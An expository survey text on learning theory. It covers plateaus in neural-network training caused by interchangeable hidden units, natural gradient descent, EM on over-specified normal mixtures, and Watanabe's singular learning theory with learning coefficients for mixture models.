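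$$\frac{C}{G}\,\varepsilon^{-(S-H)},$$

where $C$ depends on the architecture and the bounds on weights and inputs. Earlier bounds had the exponent $S$. The proof rescales each unit until one of its weights reaches the boundary of the allowed range. This leaves one fewer weight per unit to approximate, and the permutations then group the remaining settings into sets of $G$ copies.

For one input and one layer of 128 units, $S=385$ and $S-H=257$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound by $2^{257}$ instead of $2^{385}$. Accounting for permutations divides the bound by $128!$, about $3.9\times10^{215}$. The logarithm of the covering number is what matters for learning, and this factor has only a modest effect on it. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and all weights and inputs between $-1$ and 1, dividing by $128!$ lowers the logarithm of the bound from about 3,780 to 3,290.

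Rescaling also removes a smaller fraction of the parameters as networks become wider. In a deep network with $W$ units per layer, it removes about one parameter in $W+1$, or 0.1% for $W=1000$. These symmetries therefore cannot explain why very large networks generalise well.

Deng and colleagues also proved matching lower bounds. The exponent $S-H$ cannot be improved for any depth, as long as every hidden layer has at least two units. The divisor $G$ is correct for one hidden layer. They proved that it is also correct for deeper networks under an assumption: for almost every weight setting with full functional dimension, the only other such settings that compute the same function are its permutations and rescalings. It is unknown whether deep ReLU networks satisfy this assumption.

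The effective dimension $S-H$ also limits how accurately a network can be learned. In regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$, no method can guarantee a mean squared error below about $\sigma^2(S-H)/n$ for every true function in the class when $n$ is large. Least squares achieves this rate up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. The limit applies to the hardest functions in the class, so the error may be smaller when the true function needs fewer units.

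Rescaling depends on an activation function with a single kink. ReLU6, which caps ReLU at 6, has a second kink that fixes a scale, so only permutations remain. For activation functions of this kind, Deng and colleagues' upper bound has exponent $S$, but their general lower bound has exponent only $(S-H)/7$.

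## From 1995: why training slows near settings with interchangeable units

A network's training loss often stays almost flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, traced one such plateau to hidden units that have not yet become different from one another.

They studied online learning, in which each training step uses one new example. A "student" network learns to copy a fixed "teacher" network, and both have the form

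$$f(x,w)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}s(w_j\cdot x),\qquad s(z)=\operatorname{erf}(z/\sqrt2),$$

where $s$ has much the same shape as tanh. The output weights are fixed at 1, so relabelling is the only symmetry. The $N$ inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the teacher's weight vectors $b_1,\dots,b_K$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. When $N$ is large, the progress of training depends only on the inner products between the weight vectors, and Saad and Solla derived exact differential equations for these. Time in the equations is $\alpha$, the number of examples divided by $N$.

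In their main example, both networks have three units and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1. The error is half the mean squared difference between the two outputs, so a student that always outputs zero has an error of 0.5. Random starting weights in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to every teacher vector, so no student unit starts noticeably more aligned with one teacher unit than with another. The weight vectors of all three student units drift towards the same multiple of $b_1+b_2+b_3$, and the error settles on a plateau, at a height of 0.0203 according to the theory for small learning rates. Much later, each student unit specialises in a different teacher unit and the error falls to zero.

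### The sum and difference of two units

Two units are enough to show why this takes so long. Let $f_0$ be the teacher's function. On average, the weights of student unit $j$ change at the rate

$$\frac{dw_j}{d\alpha}=\eta\,\mathbb E\big[(f_0-f)\,s'(w_j\cdot x)\,x\big].$$

The prediction error $f_0-f$ is the same for both units, so two units with equal weights receive equal updates and stay equal forever. Now let $\bar w=(w_1+w_2)/2$ be half the sum of the weights and $\delta=w_1-w_2$ their difference. Subtracting the two equations gives, for small $\delta$,

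$$\frac{d\delta}{d\alpha}\approx\eta B\delta,\qquad B=\mathbb E\big[(f_0-f)\,s''(\bar w\cdot x)\,xx^{\top}\big].$$

The difference therefore grows in proportion to its current size, and a tiny difference grows very slowly.

The sum is not limited in this way and soon brings $\bar w$ to $(b_1+b_2)/\sqrt6$, where two identical units make the best prediction possible from $(b_1+b_2)\cdot x$ alone. The remaining error of 0.0116 comes from $(b_1-b_2)\cdot x$, which cannot affect the student's output until its units differ. Near this point, an error in the length of $\bar w$ shrinks by a factor of $e$ every $1.7/\eta$ units of time, while a difference along $b_1-b_2$ takes $15.2/\eta$ to grow by the same factor. With $\eta=0.1$, these times are 17 and 152 examples per input.

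The difference $\delta$ takes about 700 examples per input to grow from 0.001 to 0.1. At 0.1, it has lowered the error by only 1.4%, because the error depends on the square of $\delta$. If the difference starts a thousand times smaller, the plateau is longer by about 1,050 examples per input. Halving the learning rate doubles the length of the plateau. For a large number of units $K$, Saad and Solla's formula gives a growth time of about $2\pi K/\eta$, so wider networks of this kind take longer to specialise.

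### Splitting a unit

Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, found the same kind of obstacle without assuming a teacher network or a particular input distribution. They start with a network of $H-1$ hidden units at a critical point, where the gradient of the loss is zero. They then replace one hidden unit, which has input weights $u$ and output weight $a$, with two units that both have input weights $u$ and have output weights $qa$ and $(1-q)a$.

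The larger network computes the same function for every $q$. Its gradient is also zero for every $q$, because the derivative with respect to each new output weight equals the one for the old unit, and the derivatives with respect to the input weights equal the old ones multiplied by $q$ or $1-q$. A single critical point of the smaller network therefore becomes a line of critical points of the larger one.

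To see whether this line attracts nearby settings, we can pull the two units apart so that their first-order effects on the output cancel. This means changing their input weights to $u+(1-q)\delta$ and $u-q\delta$. For squared error on data $(x_i,y_i)$, the loss changes by approximately

$$\tfrac12\,q(1-q)\,\delta^{\top}A\,\delta,\qquad A=a\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,s''(u\cdot x_i)\,x_ix_i^{\top}.$$

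The factor $q(1-q)$ is positive when $q$ is between 0 and 1 and negative otherwise. Fukumizu and Amari proved the following when the smaller network is at a minimum with positive curvature in every direction:

- If $A$ is positive definite, the points with $0<q<1$ are local minima and the points outside this segment are saddles, from which some directions lead downhill.
- If $A$ is negative definite, the segment consists of saddles and the rest of the line outside it consists of local minima.
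- If $A$ has eigenvalues of both signs, the whole line consists of saddles.

With one input and no biases, $A$ is a single number, so part of the line attracts unless that number is zero. In the two-unit example above, $q=\tfrac12$ and $A$ is a negative multiple of $B$. Making the units differ lowers the loss there, so the student eventually escapes. Fukumizu and Amari also considered adding a unit with zero input weights and zero output weight, whose bias can take any value. This produces another line of critical points, all saddles.

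A line with both parts can produce a severe plateau. The parameters approach the attracting part, where the average gradient vanishes. In online learning, the randomness of the examples moves $q$ back and forth along the line until it reaches the part made of saddles, where the parameters can escape. A random walk needs about a hundred times as long to cover ten times the distance, so the escape can be very slow. Training on the full dataset lacks this randomness, so it would converge to the attracting part and stay there.

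Randomness can also slow training. Fujiwara (2020), working with Sato and Tsutsui, analysed a two-unit tanh network and found much longer plateaus with noisy training than with noise-free gradient descent. Both units receive the same random examples, and this shared noise can pull their weights together.

### On the singular set and near it

Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) combined these results with others on normal mixtures and connected the slow training of both models to the singular set, the points where the Fisher information matrix is not invertible. In 2008 Wei and colleagues distinguished plateaus on this set from plateaus near it. If part of the set attracts, as in Fukumizu and Amari's first case, the parameters reach it and wander along it. If the set consists of saddles, as with Saad and Solla's plateau, the parameters only pass near it, and the delay depends on how close they come.

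Training also slows when the true function needs fewer units than the network has. Cousseau, Ozeki and Amari studied this case in *Dynamics of learning in multilayer perceptrons near singularities*. The singular set then contains the best possible parameters. If two units have to merge into one, a difference $\delta$ between them changes the output by order $\delta^2$, so the loss is of order $\delta^4$ and its gradient of order $\delta^3$. The difference then shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$ with training time $t$, so the total training time must quadruple to halve it.

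Esser and Nielsen (2026), in *Characterizing Learning Dynamics under Relative Reparameterization of Singular Models*, state the same result as a rate. When two mixture means or two hidden units differ by $\varepsilon$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error by about $1-c\varepsilon^2$ for some constant $c$. This slowing does much less harm than a plateau because the loss is already close to its minimum and falls like $1/t^2$. The function is therefore nearly right while the individual weights are still changing.

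### Natural gradient descent

Ordinary gradient descent measures the size of a step by how far the parameters move. Natural gradient descent, which Amari proposed in 1998, measures it by how much the model's distribution changes. To do so, it multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,I(w)^{-1}\nabla L(w).$$

The two-unit example shows why this helps. Near the plateau, the gradient with respect to the difference is proportional to $\delta$. But changing $\delta$ slightly alters the output by an amount that is also proportional to $\delta$, so the Fisher information about the difference is proportional to $\delta^2$. Dividing one by the other gives

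$$\frac{d\delta}{dt}=\frac{k}{\delta},\qquad \delta(t)=\sqrt{\delta(0)^2+2kt},$$

for some positive constant $k$, once the sum has settled. The closer together the units are, the faster they separate, and a tiny initial difference costs almost no extra time.

Rattray and Saad (1999), in *Analysis of Natural Gradient Descent for Multilayer Neural Networks*, solved the equations for the same student and teacher networks. The plateau vanished in the limit of a small learning rate, but at larger rates the noise of online learning brought it back. With the best possible schedule of learning rates for each method, the time to leave the plateau grew like $K^2$ for natural gradient descent and $K^{8/3}$ for ordinary gradient descent. Going from 10 units to 100 therefore multiplies the time by 100 and about 460, respectively.

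They also trained a two-unit student on teachers with one, two and three units. Ordinary gradient descent followed a similar course with all three teachers, whereas natural gradient descent had no visible plateau when the teacher had only one unit. This suggests that ordinary gradient descent is slowed by separating the student's units, whether or not the task requires it.

In *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, Inoue, Park and Okada made learning harder by reducing the angle between the weight vectors of a two-unit teacher. At small angles, merged student units fit the teacher almost perfectly, so little error remains to separate them. Under ordinary gradient descent, the plateau's length grew roughly as the inverse cube of the angle, so halving the angle made the plateau about eight times as long. Natural gradient descent with a small learning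 rate had almost no plateau at any angle they tried. Simulations with 1,000 inputs agreed with the theory.

Both papers assume that the exact Fisher matrix is available, which it rarely is. Computing it requires the distribution of the inputs. For a network with a million weights, the matrix has $10^{12}$ entries, and inverting it is even harder than storing it. Yang and Amari found a method that takes less computation for Gaussian inputs, but real inputs may be far from Gaussian. The learning rate is also hard to set. In Rattray and Saad's noiseless examples, the best rate was of order $K^{-2}$ on the plateau and $K^{-1}$ afterwards.

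A more basic objection is that the matrix has no inverse on the singular set. The speed $k/\delta$ grows without bound near the set, so an update with an ordinary step size can move the parameters far away. A common precaution is to add a small constant $\kappa$ to the diagonal of the matrix before inverting it. In the example, this changes the speed to about $k\delta/(\delta^2+\kappa)$. When $\delta^2$ is much smaller than $\kappa$, the difference $\delta$ again grows at a rate proportional to its size, and part of the plateau returns.

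Esser and Nielsen claim that a change of coordinates can achieve the same gain without the Fisher matrix, but this is doubtful. They replace two means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ by $\mu_1$ and $\Delta=\mu_2-\mu_1$, do the same for the weights of two hidden units, and state that ordinary gradient descent then converges at a steady rate even when the components or units coincide. However, the change of coordinates is linear and invertible, so by the transformation rule they cite, the Fisher matrix is singular in the new coordinates wherever it was singular in the old ones. The loss is also still of order $\Delta^4$ when the true difference is zero. For natural gradient descent, the two coordinate systems give identical steps wherever the Fisher matrix is invertible, although Esser and Nielsen state different convergence rates for them.

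A nonlinear change can help in simple cases. Using $\Delta^2$ as the coordinate, for example, turns the loss $\Delta^4$ into an ordinary quadratic.

### The EM algorithm with a surplus component

Statisticians usually fit normal mixtures with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It alternates between calculating the probability that each observation belongs to each component and re-estimating the components using these probabilities as weights.

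Suppose we fit $\tfrac12N(-\theta,1)+\tfrac12N(\theta,1)$ to a large sample from $N(0,1)$, so that the correct value of $\theta$ is 0. One round of EM replaces $\theta$ by the average of $X\tanh(\theta X)$, which for small $\theta$ is

$$\mathbb E[X\tanh(\theta X)]\approx\theta-\theta^3.$$

At $\theta=0.1$, a round removes only 1% of the error. After $t$ rounds, $\theta$ is about $1/\sqrt{2t}$, so it takes about 50 rounds to reach 0.1 and 200 to reach 0.05. The same cubic term slows the merging of two hidden units.

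Estimating the variance as well makes EM much slower for one-dimensional data. A smaller variance can hide the separation of the means, as with the splits that reached only the rate $n^{-1/8}$, so the correction shrinks from order $\theta^3$ to $\theta^7$. In two or more dimensions, a single variance shared by all directions cannot hide a separation along just one, so the correction stays at order $\theta^3$.

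Ren, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond EM Algorithm on Over-specified Two-Component Location-Scale Gaussian Mixtures*, compare these cases with well-separated components, using results by Dwivedi and others. The table gives orders of magnitude for $n$ observations in $m$ dimensions, and the numerical examples omit the constants.

| Fitted mixture | EM iterations | Final error in the means | Iterations and error for $n=10{,}000$ |
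|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two well-separated components | $\log(n/m)$ | $(m/n)^{1/2}$ | 9 and 0.01 ($m=1$) |
| One surplus component, $m\ge2$ | $(n/m)^{1/2}$ | $(m/n)^{1/4}$ | 71 and 0.12 ($m=2$) |
| One surplus component, $m=1$ | $n^{3/4}$ | $n^{-1/8}$ | 1,000 and 0.32 |

A surplus component therefore increases both the computing time and the final error. Ren and colleagues removed only the extra computing time. Their algorithm expresses the variance as a function of $\theta$ and uses gradient descent with exponentially growing steps, which compensate for the shrinking gradient. It needs only about $\log n$ iterations, but its final error is of the same order as EM's because the data, not the algorithm, limit the accuracy. The growing steps also make it diverge if it runs for too long. The guarantee applies to the best iterate, so the user needs a way to identify it, such as the error on held-out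 data.

The analysis covers two components of equal weight placed symmetrically around zero. Ren and colleagues discuss extensions to other covariance matrices and to asymmetric means.

### Two units trained for two million steps

Real datasets are finite and noisy, so the parameters with the lowest training loss are not the true ones. Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, followed a network with two tanh units and no biases past its plateau to see where it ends up. The true function, $2\tanh(x)$, needs only one unit. They drew 100 inputs from $N(0,1)$ and ran gradient descent on the full dataset for two million steps, once without noise in the outputs and once with noise of standard deviation 0.2.

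In both runs, the parameters first stayed for a while on a plateau near the singular set and then moved towards the true parameter set. The training loss continued to fall there in the run without noise, but in the run with noise it levelled off, and the parameters later drifted away to a setting that fitted the noise. Maleknia and Sato call this a saddle-saddle-attractor scenario, with the plateau and the true set as the saddles and the overfitted solution as the attractor. They counted two unstable directions on the plateau and usually one near the true set.

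They prove that with noisy data, the true parameter set almost surely contains no critical point of the training loss, so gradient descent cannot converge there. The two runs were nearly identical early in training, so the network fitted the noise only later. Stopping early would therefore have given a better function than training to convergence.

Their theorem that the overfitted solution is unique, apart from swaps and sign flips, is less convincing. Its proof treats the set of possible output vectors as a smooth surface with a single closest point to the data. But the surface need not be smooth where a smaller network could compute the same function, as is the case for the true function in the experiment. So the evidence for a single endpoint is mainly numerical and comes from a model with four weights.

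### Plateaus and power laws from small initial weights

Large networks can have many plateaus or none that are visible, and their loss often falls as a power of training time. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, derive both kinds of curve from an approximation for small weights. They make three assumptions about a layer:

- Relabelling its units leaves the output unchanged.
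- The output is three times continuously differentiable in the weights.
- If all the weights of one unit are zero, the gradient with respect to those weights is zero too, whatever the other units do.

The third assumption removes the linear terms from the Taylor expansion around zero, along with the terms that mix two units. Relabelling symmetry then forces every remaining quadratic term to have the same coefficients, so

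$$f(x,W)\approx f(x,0)+\sum_j w_j^{\top}A(x)\,w_j,$$

where $w_j$ contains all the weights of unit $j$ and the matrix $A(x)$ depends on the architecture. For a tanh unit, the quadratic term is just $a_j\,b_j\cdot x$, the output weight times the input to the unit. The units can also be whole attention heads. At this order, the query and key weights have no effect, and each head simply averages over its inputs.

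Training then depends on the weights only through the matrix $M=\sum_jw_jw_j^{\top}$, whose size does not grow with the number of units. In general its equations have no explicit solution. If the matrices $A(x)$ for different inputs have the same eigenvectors, the strengths $z_k$ of the features follow the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use for competing species. If the features are also uncorrelated over the data, each one grows independently:

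$$\frac{dz_k}{dt}=z_k(r_k-C_kz_k).$$

Here $r_k$ measures how strongly feature $k$ is related to the target, and $C_k$ limits its growth. Starting from a small value $\varepsilon$, the feature becomes noticeable at about $t=\log(1/\varepsilon)/r_k$. With $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, features with $r=1$ and $r=0.5$ appear at about $t=9$ and $t=18$. With $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$, they appear at about $t=18$ and $t=37$. The gap between them doubles, but each feature still rises as quickly as before once it becomes noticeable, so the loss curve looks more like a staircase.

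If there are many features, the steps can blend into a power law. Suppose $r_k$ falls like $k^{-\alpha_2}$ and the contribution of feature $k$ to the loss falls like $k^{-\alpha_1}$, with $\alpha_1>1$. By the rescaled time $\tau=t/\log(1/\varepsilon)$, the network has learned roughly the first $\tau^{1/\alpha_2}$ features. Adding up the contributions of the others gives a remaining loss of order

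$$\tau^{-(\alpha_1-1)/\alpha_2}.$$

Ziyin and colleagues compared the approximation with a two-layer perceptron, a convolutional network and two kinds of attention layer, each trained with gradient descent, momentum and Adam. The approximation followed the original models almost exactly when the initial weights had standard deviation 0.01, but visibly departed from them at 0.2. The targets in this test were themselves quadratic forms, which favours the approximation, though an appendix includes tests on real datasets.

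To test the power law, they built a tanh network whose inputs were cosine waves with suitably decreasing strengths. Its loss fell at close to the predicted rate for three settings. An ordinary tanh network trained on the raw input did not follow a power law. The theory therefore predicts the exponent when the features have a power-law spectrum, but does not explain why real data would produce one. It also describes how loss changes with training time, not with model or dataset size as in the better-known scaling laws. The smoothness assumption excludes ReLU units, and biases and normalisation layers need separate treatment.

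The third assumption creates the plateau near zero. Relabelling symmetry explains less than the derivation might suggest; it makes the equations take the same form for every unit and many architectures. A network with a single unit, $a\tanh(bx)$, has nothing to relabel, yet it also has a plateau near zero, because the gradient of each weight is proportional to the other weight. Saad and Solla's plateau has a different origin, since their output weights are fixed at 1, which violates the third assumption. Their units separate because of the curvature of $s$, which a quadratic form for tanh units leaves out. Ziyin and colleagues report plateaus in their own experiments that the approximation misses and attribute them to higher-order terms.

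### Specialisation in wide networks

Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, returned to Saad and Solla's question for networks whose width $K$ grows in proportion to the number of inputs $N$. The teacher and student have equal width and fixed, equal output weights. For activation functions such as ReLU, the student first needs on the order of $N$ examples to learn the linear part of the teacher's function, then on the order of $N^2$ to learn the quadratic part. The loss then plateaus.

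The units on this plateau are not copies of one another. The student's weight vectors match the teacher's only up to a rotation that mixes the units, and every such rotation gives the same linear and quadratic parts once the sum of the vectors is also correct. Only the higher-order terms of the activation function favour the settings in which each student unit matches one teacher unit. Let $r$ be the degree of the first such term, which is 4 for ReLU. At a fixed learning rate, Zhou and colleagues estimate that specialisation begins after a number of examples of order

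$$\frac{K^{1+r/2}}{(\log K)^{(r-2)/2}}.$$

In simulations with up to 560 units and 560 inputs, the start of specialisation followed this formula for $r$ from 3 to 6. For ReLU, the formula gives $K^3/\log K$. Doubling both the width and the number of inputs therefore quadruples the number of weights but multiplies the number of examples needed to leave the plateau by nearly eight.

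## From 1999: how singularities change the Bayesian posterior and its error

Surplus components and hidden units make parameters hard to estimate and slow to train. They harm Bayesian prediction much less, since it averages over the posterior instead of choosing one parameter value. Watanabe proved in *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines* (1999) that the free energy of a singular model grows like $\lambda\log n$, where the learning coefficient $\lambda$ is at most $d/2$ and often smaller. The average prediction error is then about $\lambda/n$.

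### From the marginal likelihood to a volume

Let $S_n=-\frac1n\sum_i\log q(X_i)$, whose average is the entropy $S$ of the true distribution, and let $K_n(w)=\frac1n\sum_i\log\frac{q(X_i)}{p(X_i\mid w)}$, whose average is the divergence $K(w)$. The likelihood of $w$ is $e^{-nS_n-nK_n(w)}$, so

$$F_n=nS_n-\log\int e^{-nK_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

The first term is the score of the true distribution itself. The second is the price of not knowing $w$.

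Suppose for the moment that $K_n$ equals $K$. The integrand then depends on $w$ only through $K(w)$, so all we need is the prior probability $V(t)$ of the region where $K(w)<t$. For small $t$ it has the form

$$V(t)\approx c\,t^{\lambda}(-\log t)^{m-1},$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive rational number and the multiplicity $m$ is an integer between 1 and $d$. Differentiating $V$ gives the density of $t$, and substituting $s=nt$ gives

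$$\int e^{-nK(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw\approx\frac{c\lambda}{n^{\lambda}}\int_0^\infty s^{\lambda-1}e^{-s}(\log n-\log s)^{m-1}ds\approx c\lambda\,\Gamma(\lambda)\,\frac{(\log n)^{m-1}}{n^{\lambda}}.$$

Taking minus the logarithm yields the free-energy theorem:

$$F_n=nS_n+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O_p(1),$$

where the last term stays bounded in probability as $n$ grows.

In a regular model, $V(t)$ is proportional to $t^{d/2}$, so $\lambda=d/2$ and $m=1$, as in the Bayesian information criterion. Relabelled copies of a true parameter change only the constant $c$, but a continuum of true parameters changes the exponent.

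The exponent cannot exceed $d/2$ if the prior is positive at a true parameter $w_0$. Near $w_0$, $K(w)$ is at most a constant times $|w-w_0|^2$, so the region $K<t$ contains a ball of radius proportional to $\sqrt t$.

It remains to put the noise back. Let $F_0(n)=-\log\int e^{-nK}\varphi\,dw$ be the noiseless version. Jensen's inequality shows that the average of $F_n-nS$ is at most $F_0(n)$. For a lower bound, let $A_n$ be the largest value of $\sqrt n\,|K_n(w)-K(w)|/\sqrt{K(w)}$ over all $w$. Then

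$$nK_n\ge nK-A_n\sqrt{nK}\ge\tfrac12\big(nK-A_n^2\big),$$

so the average of $F_n-nS$ is at least $F_0(n/2)$ minus half the average of $A_n^2$. Watanabe proved that this average stays bounded when the parameters lie in a bounded region. Since $F_0(n/2)$ and $F_0(n)$ differ by only about $\lambda\log2$, noise cannot change the terms that grow with $n$.

### The zeta function and resolution of singularities

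For most models $V(t)$ is hard to compute directly. Watanabe reads $\lambda$ and $m$ from the zeta function

$$\zeta(z)=\int K(w)^z\varphi(w)\,dw,$$

which averages a power of $K$ over the prior. If $t=K(w)$ has density $t^{\lambda-1}(-\log t)^{m-1}$ between 0 and 1, then

$$\zeta(z)=\int_0^1t^{z+\lambda-1}(-\log t)^{m-1}dt=\frac{(m-1)!}{(z+\lambda)^m}.$$

This function has a pole of order $m$ at $z=-\lambda$. Higher-order terms in the density only add poles further to the left, so in general $-\lambda$ is the largest pole.

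The integral itself converges only to the right of that pole. To extend it, Watanabe used a theorem by Sato, Bernstein and others: for every analytic $K$, some differential operator turns $K^{z+1}$ into $b(z)K^z$, where $b$ is a polynomial with negative rational roots. For $K=w^2$, differentiating twice is enough:

$$\frac{d^2}{dw^2}\,w^{2(z+1)}=(2z+2)(2z+1)\,w^{2z}.$$

Integrating by parts gives $\zeta(z)$ as an integral that converges further to the left in the complex plane, divided by $(2z+2)(2z+1)$. The largest root of this denominator is $-\tfrac12$, which matches $\lambda=\tfrac12$ for one regular parameter.

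Resolution of singularities gives a practical way to find the poles. Hironaka proved in 1964 that finitely many patches with new coordinates $w=g(u)$ can turn any analytic $K$ into a product of powers. On each patch,

$$K(g(u))=u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d},\qquad\varphi(g(u))\,|g'(u)|=b(u)\,\big|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}\big|,$$

where $|g'(u)|$ is the factor by which the change of coordinates scales volume and $b(u)$ is positive. Up to positive factors, the zeta function splits into one-dimensional integrals:

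$$\int_0^1u_j^{2k_jz+h_j}du_j=\frac1{2k_jz+h_j+1}.$$

Each has a pole at $-(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$. The learning coefficient is therefore the smallest value of $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$ across all patches and coordinates, and $m$ is the largest number of coordinates that attain this minimum on a single patch.

The bowl $K=w_1^2+w_2^2$ is not a product of powers, but substituting $w_1=u_1$ and $w_2=u_1u_2$ makes it one, up to a positive factor, with $K=u_1^2(1+u_2^2)$. The area factor is $|u_1|$, so the coordinate $u_1$ gives $(1+1)/2=1$, which equals $d/2$ as expected. Geometers call such a substitution a blow-up because it replaces the point $w=0$ with the line $u_1=0$.

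### A mixture with one free mean

Take the model $(1-a)N(0,1)+aN(\mu,1)$ with true distribution $N(0,1)$ and a uniform prior on a bounded region. Near the crossing of the two lines of true parameters, $K\approx\tfrac12a^2\mu^2$. This is already a product of powers, with $k=1$ and $h=0$ for both coordinates. Each gives $(0+1)/2$, so

$$\lambda=\tfrac12,\qquad m=2,$$

whereas $d/2=1$.

The volume calculation explains the multiplicity. For a given $a$, the condition $K<t$ allows values of $|\mu|$ up to $\sqrt{2t}/a$. Integrating this width over $a$ gives $\sqrt{2t}\int da/a$, where the lower limit is the value of $a$ at which the width reaches the full range of $\mu$. The integral contributes a factor of order $\log(1/t)$. If $\mu$ ranges from $-1$ to 1, about 18% of the prior probability lies where $\tfrac12a^2\mu^2<0.001$.

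*Illustrating Watanabe’s Singular Learning Theory with a Gaussian Mixture Model* obtains the same $\lambda$ and $m$ through the blow-up $a=u_1$, $\mu=u_1u_2$. Then $K\approx\tfrac12u_1^4u_2^2$ with area factor $|u_1|$, and the two coordinates give $(1+1)/4$ and $(0+1)/2$. The original coordinates work just as well, although the paper describes the blow-up as strictly necessary. The results agree because $\lambda$ and $m$ do not depend on the resolution chosen.

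A second check comes from Kariya and Watanabe (2018), in *Asymptotic Analysis of the Bayesian Likelihood Ratio for Testing Homogeneity*, who let $\mu$ be uniform between 0 and $B_0/\sqrt n$. Their proof shows that the marginal likelihood of the mixture, divided by that of $N(0,1)$, approaches

$$\frac1{B_0}\int_0^{B_0}\log\Big(\frac{B_0}{t}\Big)\,e^{t\xi-t^2/2}\,dt,$$

where $\xi$ is $\sqrt n$ times the sample mean. The variable $t$ stands for $\sqrt n\,a\mu$, and the logarithm counts the ways to divide the same product between $a$ and $\mu$. A fixed range $B$ corresponds to $B_0=B\sqrt n$. Substituting this goes beyond their theorem, but it gives a ratio of order $(\log n)/\sqrt n$, exactly what $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $m=2$ predict.

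For $n=1000$, the penalty $\tfrac12\log n-\log\log n$ is about 1.5, plus a constant. The BIC penalty for two parameters is 6.9.

### A mixture with both means free

Now let the model be $(1-a)N(\mu_1,1)+aN(\mu_2,1)$, again with true distribution $N(0,1)$. It has three parameters, so $d/2=\tfrac32$. Convenient coordinates are the mean of the mixture and the gap between the components:

$$u=(1-a)\mu_1+a\mu_2,\qquad v=\mu_2-\mu_1.$$

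For fixed $a$, this change from $(\mu_1,\mu_2)$ to $(u,v)$ preserves area. The mixture has mean $u$ and variance $1+a(1-a)v^2$. Since the data reveal a wrong mean or a wrong variance through the square of the discrepancy, the leading terms are

$$K\approx\tfrac12u^2+\tfrac14a^2(1-a)^2v^4.$$

Near $a=0$ this behaves like $u^2+a^2v^4$. The case $a=1$ is the same with the labels swapped.

For $K<t$, the mean $u$ must lie within about $\sqrt t$ of zero and the gap $v$ within about $t^{1/4}/\sqrt a$. The volume is of order

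$$t^{1/2}\cdot t^{1/4}\int_0^1\frac{da}{\sqrt a}.$$

This time the integral over $a$ is finite, so no logarithm appears, and $\lambda=\tfrac34$ with $m=1$.

Resolution gives the same answer. Setting $u=c\,a\,v^2$ turns $u^2+a^2v^4$ into $a^2v^4(1+c^2)$, with volume factor $|a|v^2$. The coordinate $a$ gives $(1+1)/2=1$ and $v$ gives $(2+1)/4=\tfrac34$. The other patches give no smaller value. Watanabe resolved the function $(ab+c)^2+a^2b^4$, which comes from a small neural network, and found $\lambda=\tfrac34$ and $m=1$. With $u=ab+c$ and $v=b$, this is the mixture's function.

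Aoyagi proved the same value, $\lambda=\tfrac34$, for exactly this mixture in 2010, according to Imai's *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019). Imai also estimated $\lambda$ from the variance of the log-likelihood under a flattened posterior, running 1,000 simulations at each sample size. The average estimate fell from 0.835 with 50 observations to 0.764 with 1,000 observations. For a two-component binomial mixture fitted to data from a single binomial, the formula in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) gives an upper bound on $\lambda$ that is also $\tfrac34$.

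The table sets both mixtures beside the toy models from the beginning.

| Model | True distribution | $K$ behaves like | $d/2$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $N(w^2,1)$ | $N(1,1)$ | $(w-1)^2$ near 1, $(w+1)^2$ near $-1$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $N(w^2,1)$ | $N(0,1)$ | $w^4$ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| $N(ab,1)$ | $N(1,1)$ | squared distance from a curve | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $N(ab,1)$ | $N(0,1)$ | $a^2b^2$ | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
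| Mixture, one free mean | $N(0,1)$ | $a^2\mu^2$ | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Mixture, two free means | $N(0,1)$ | $u^2+a^2v^4$ | 3/2 | 3/4 | 1 |

A smooth curve of true parameters only removes one dimension from the count. For $N(ab,1)$ with true mean 1, $\lambda$ is the same as for the one-parameter model $N(c,1)$. In the two-mean mixture, two directions lead away from the sheet of true parameters where the means coincide. Here $\lambda$ is lower than the value of 1 that counting these directions would give, because $K$ rises only like $v^4$ along one of them.

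With these values of $\lambda$, BIC greatly overstates the evidence against a second component. The single normal $N(\mu,1)$ has $\lambda=\tfrac12$, so its marginal likelihood exceeds that of the two-mean mixture by a factor of order $n^{3/4-1/2}=n^{1/4}$, which is about 5.6 at $n=1000$, ignoring constants. BIC would put the factor at $n^{3/2-1/2}=n$, or 1,000.

### The error of Bayesian prediction

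The Bayesian predictive density for a new observation is the average of $p(x\mid w)$ over the posterior. It is also the marginal likelihood of $n+1$ observations divided by that of $n$, so its minus log-density at $X_{n+1}$ is $F_{n+1}-F_n$. Subtracting the entropy gives the average divergence of the prediction from the truth:

$$\mathbb E[G_n]=\mathbb E[F_{n+1}]-\mathbb E[F_n]-S\approx\lambda\log\frac{n+1}{n}\approx\frac{\lambda}{n}.$$

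The free-energy theorem alone does not prove this, because a bounded remainder could jump from one $n$ to the next. The 1999 paper therefore derived the rate only under the assumption that the error has a regular expansion. Later work on the limiting posterior, which Watanabe reviews, proved that $\mathbb E[G_n]=\lambda/n+o(1/n)$.

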